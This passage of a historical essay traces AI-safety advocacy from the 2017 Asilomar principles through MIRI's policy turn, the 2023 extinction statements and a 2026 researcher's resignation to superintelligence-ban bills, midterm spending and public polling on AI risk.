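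The institute was gentler about superintelligence. In January 2017 it brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles, none of which required anyone to stop doing anything. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year. By October 2025, however, the institute was asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

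### From despair to public argument, 2022

The change began before ChatGPT, and at least one person in the field, Hendrycks, expected the public to become interested and prepared for it. He recalled moving much of his time from technical work to outreach in 2022. He expected Google to see language models as a threat to its search engine once they passed a certain score on a test of general knowledge, and he had noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming anxious about AI. His organisation ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and he held back one finished paper until GPT-4 came out so that more people would notice it.

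On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* on LessWrong. It carried an April Fool's label, but most readers took its pessimism seriously. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with a little more dignity, which he measured in the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counted the same, so moving from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 was worth as much as moving from even odds to 2 to 1.

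Yudkowsky used this measure to discourage desperate gambles. Someone who cares only about complete victory may bet everything on an unlikely assumption, whereas valuing small improvements gives them a reason to stay honest and sensible. He did not propose a public campaign. But much of the case for avoiding politics had been that technical research was a better bet, and the most famous advocate of that research now thought it would almost certainly fail.

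Katja Grace published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In it she parodied a conversation she had been hearing for years. People thought it was realistic to design a perfectly good, godlike AI that would save the world, but when that proved too hard, they dismissed coordinating to stop dangerous AI as hopelessly ambitious.

She listed technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. These examples show that people don't always build whatever they can, though the comparison with AI is imperfect because no country expected cloning to make it rich or militarily dominant.

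Grace also questioned whether AI development was an arms race, since the winner of a race to build uncontrollable AI dies along with everyone else. In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each values winning safely at 100, a rival's safe victory at 20, a world where neither builds it at 60, and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of extinction is the same whether one country races or both do.

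| Chance that racing ends in extinction | One country's choice | Its result if the rival holds back | Its result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | Race | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | Race | 50 | 30 |

At a 10 per cent risk, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. At 50 per cent, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The change comes at 40 per cent, where racing alone is worth exactly 60. So persuading governments that the danger is large can change what they want, as well as how hard they try to get it. The model leaves out how hard it is to verify what a rival is doing, and a country that distrusts its rival will still race at 50 per cent.

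### The statements of 2023 and MIRI's new strategy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Musk, but few people from the leading laboratories did. That May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

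The statement attracted the company leaders partly because it contained no specific demands. The letter had proposed a particular sacrifice, and few of the people who would have had to make that sacrifice signed it. Hendrycks said he had not wanted to use the statement to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

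Yudkowsky declined to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *TIME* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That spring Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels in May. Holly Elmore later founded its American branch.

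MIRI changed course most sharply. It had cut back its outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, but its strategy update of January 2024 put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because MIRI no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without an international agreement to halt AI progress. That May, it said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025.

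In February 2026 the two authors met the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. The next month, three years after the pause letter, Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men, with some rather esoteric signs.

### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

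In July 2026 senior figures at several AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report, lists Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and develop safeguards, and that competition strongly pressured companies not to slow down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, but they had more control over the pace of AI than almost anyone who had signed in 2023.

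Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave up his shares. He was 27, too young to have been an early advocate, and he had never specialised in safety. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic.

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints most of his public statement. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He rejected that reasoning because he thought a private company should not take such a gamble for everyone. He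 was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Two senior safety researchers who remained at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Sam Marks, publicly confirmed that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Little of this was new, as Prospect complained. But Coxon's readers had just heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and he was giving up money to speak, so he was harder to dismiss as a salesman.

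### What politicians did next

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz calling Coxon's thread "highly concerning". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with a Republican that would require AI systems to have a human-operated "kill switch". Solender found much less urgency among congressional leaders. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and its Speaker planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres.

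On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would create a Department of AI and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

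AI then became an issue in the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success in key races to anger over data centres. Public First, a political group funded by Amodei, his company and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) cautions that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

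The subject also became more partisan, as early advocates had feared. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats running against the industry while its richest donors gave mostly to Republicans. The early advocates' long silence did not prevent this, and it may have left them with less influence over how the dispute began, since most voters came to the subject through electricity bills and jobs.

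The campaigners had a large audience, but Congress had still not passed the ban by December. In a Senate speech on the 2nd, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", and he planned to reintroduce his bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

### Would the public have listened earlier?

A few polls from before ChatGPT suggest many people were already uneasy. In 2015, 44 per cent of Americans told Monmouth University they were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, the figure was 55 per cent.

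In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They asked about machines that could do nearly all economically relevant work better than people. About 34 per cent expected such machines to be harmful on balance, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 26 per cent expected them to be beneficial. Eighty-two per cent of respondents agreed that robots and AI need careful management.

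So advocates who assumed that ordinary people would laugh were probably too pessimistic. But a person can agree with a pollster and never think about the subject again, while campaigners need people who will write letters, give money or change their votes. Most voters in those years cared far more about the economy and health care.

Polls from 2026 show much stronger feeling. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Sanders cited polling in which 81 per cent of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. These results cannot show how people would have responded in 2010, because by 2026 voters had used chatbots, heard Nobel laureates talk about extinction and read about AI agents breaking into companies, and some had a data centre going up nearby.

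Most public anger about AI is not about extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that 56 per cent of voters polled called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption or the cost of living. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

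Nobody ran a large campaign against superintelligence before 2023, so the closest evidence on whether one would have worked is the Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons. That campaign had a vivid film and famous supporters, and it warned of a danger anyone could understand, but it had not won an international ban by the end of 2022.

### The case against an earlier campaign

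One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion argued that the alignment community had been tiny and had used its few good communicators well. Rob Miles had made videos about AI safety since 2017, the journalist Kelsey Piper had written about it for *Vox* since 2018, and Matheny had founded a policy institute in Washington. Moving more people into such work would have meant pulling computer scientists who weren't especially persuasive away from research. Nobody knew what to ask governments for, either, and any plan would have gone out of date within a couple of years.

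An early campaign could also have done damage. If advocates had predicted disaster in 2008 and nothing had happened by 2018, politicians might have stopped listening before the danger became plausible. More publicity could also have inspired more founders like Musk and Altman. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes a related argument about campaigning today. He thinks a badly run popular movement could lose the community's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The Center for AI Safety faced a small version of this risk when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

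These are good arguments against mass protest in 2008. They are weaker for the years after 2016, when a handful of identifiable companies were building AGI and at least one insider, Page Hedley, was proposing that they coordinate. They are weakest as arguments against preparing for later political work. The person who started the LessWrong discussion gave the example of the Federalist Society, an American network of conservative lawyers that began with students and later placed members throughout the courts. Building a similar network for AI would have taken time and some law students, but it would not have required public alarm.

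Another participant had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually and had taken a job at an AI company to advise the people making decisions. He still thought that was a good choice. But he had imagined support growing gradually, with the community asking for a little more each year, and the speed of the change in 2023 surprised him. He wrote that if he had foreseen it, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance. A few lawyers and people who understood the technology could have drafted them. Yudkowsky had already asked Hibbard in 2003 for one regulation specific enough to enforce.
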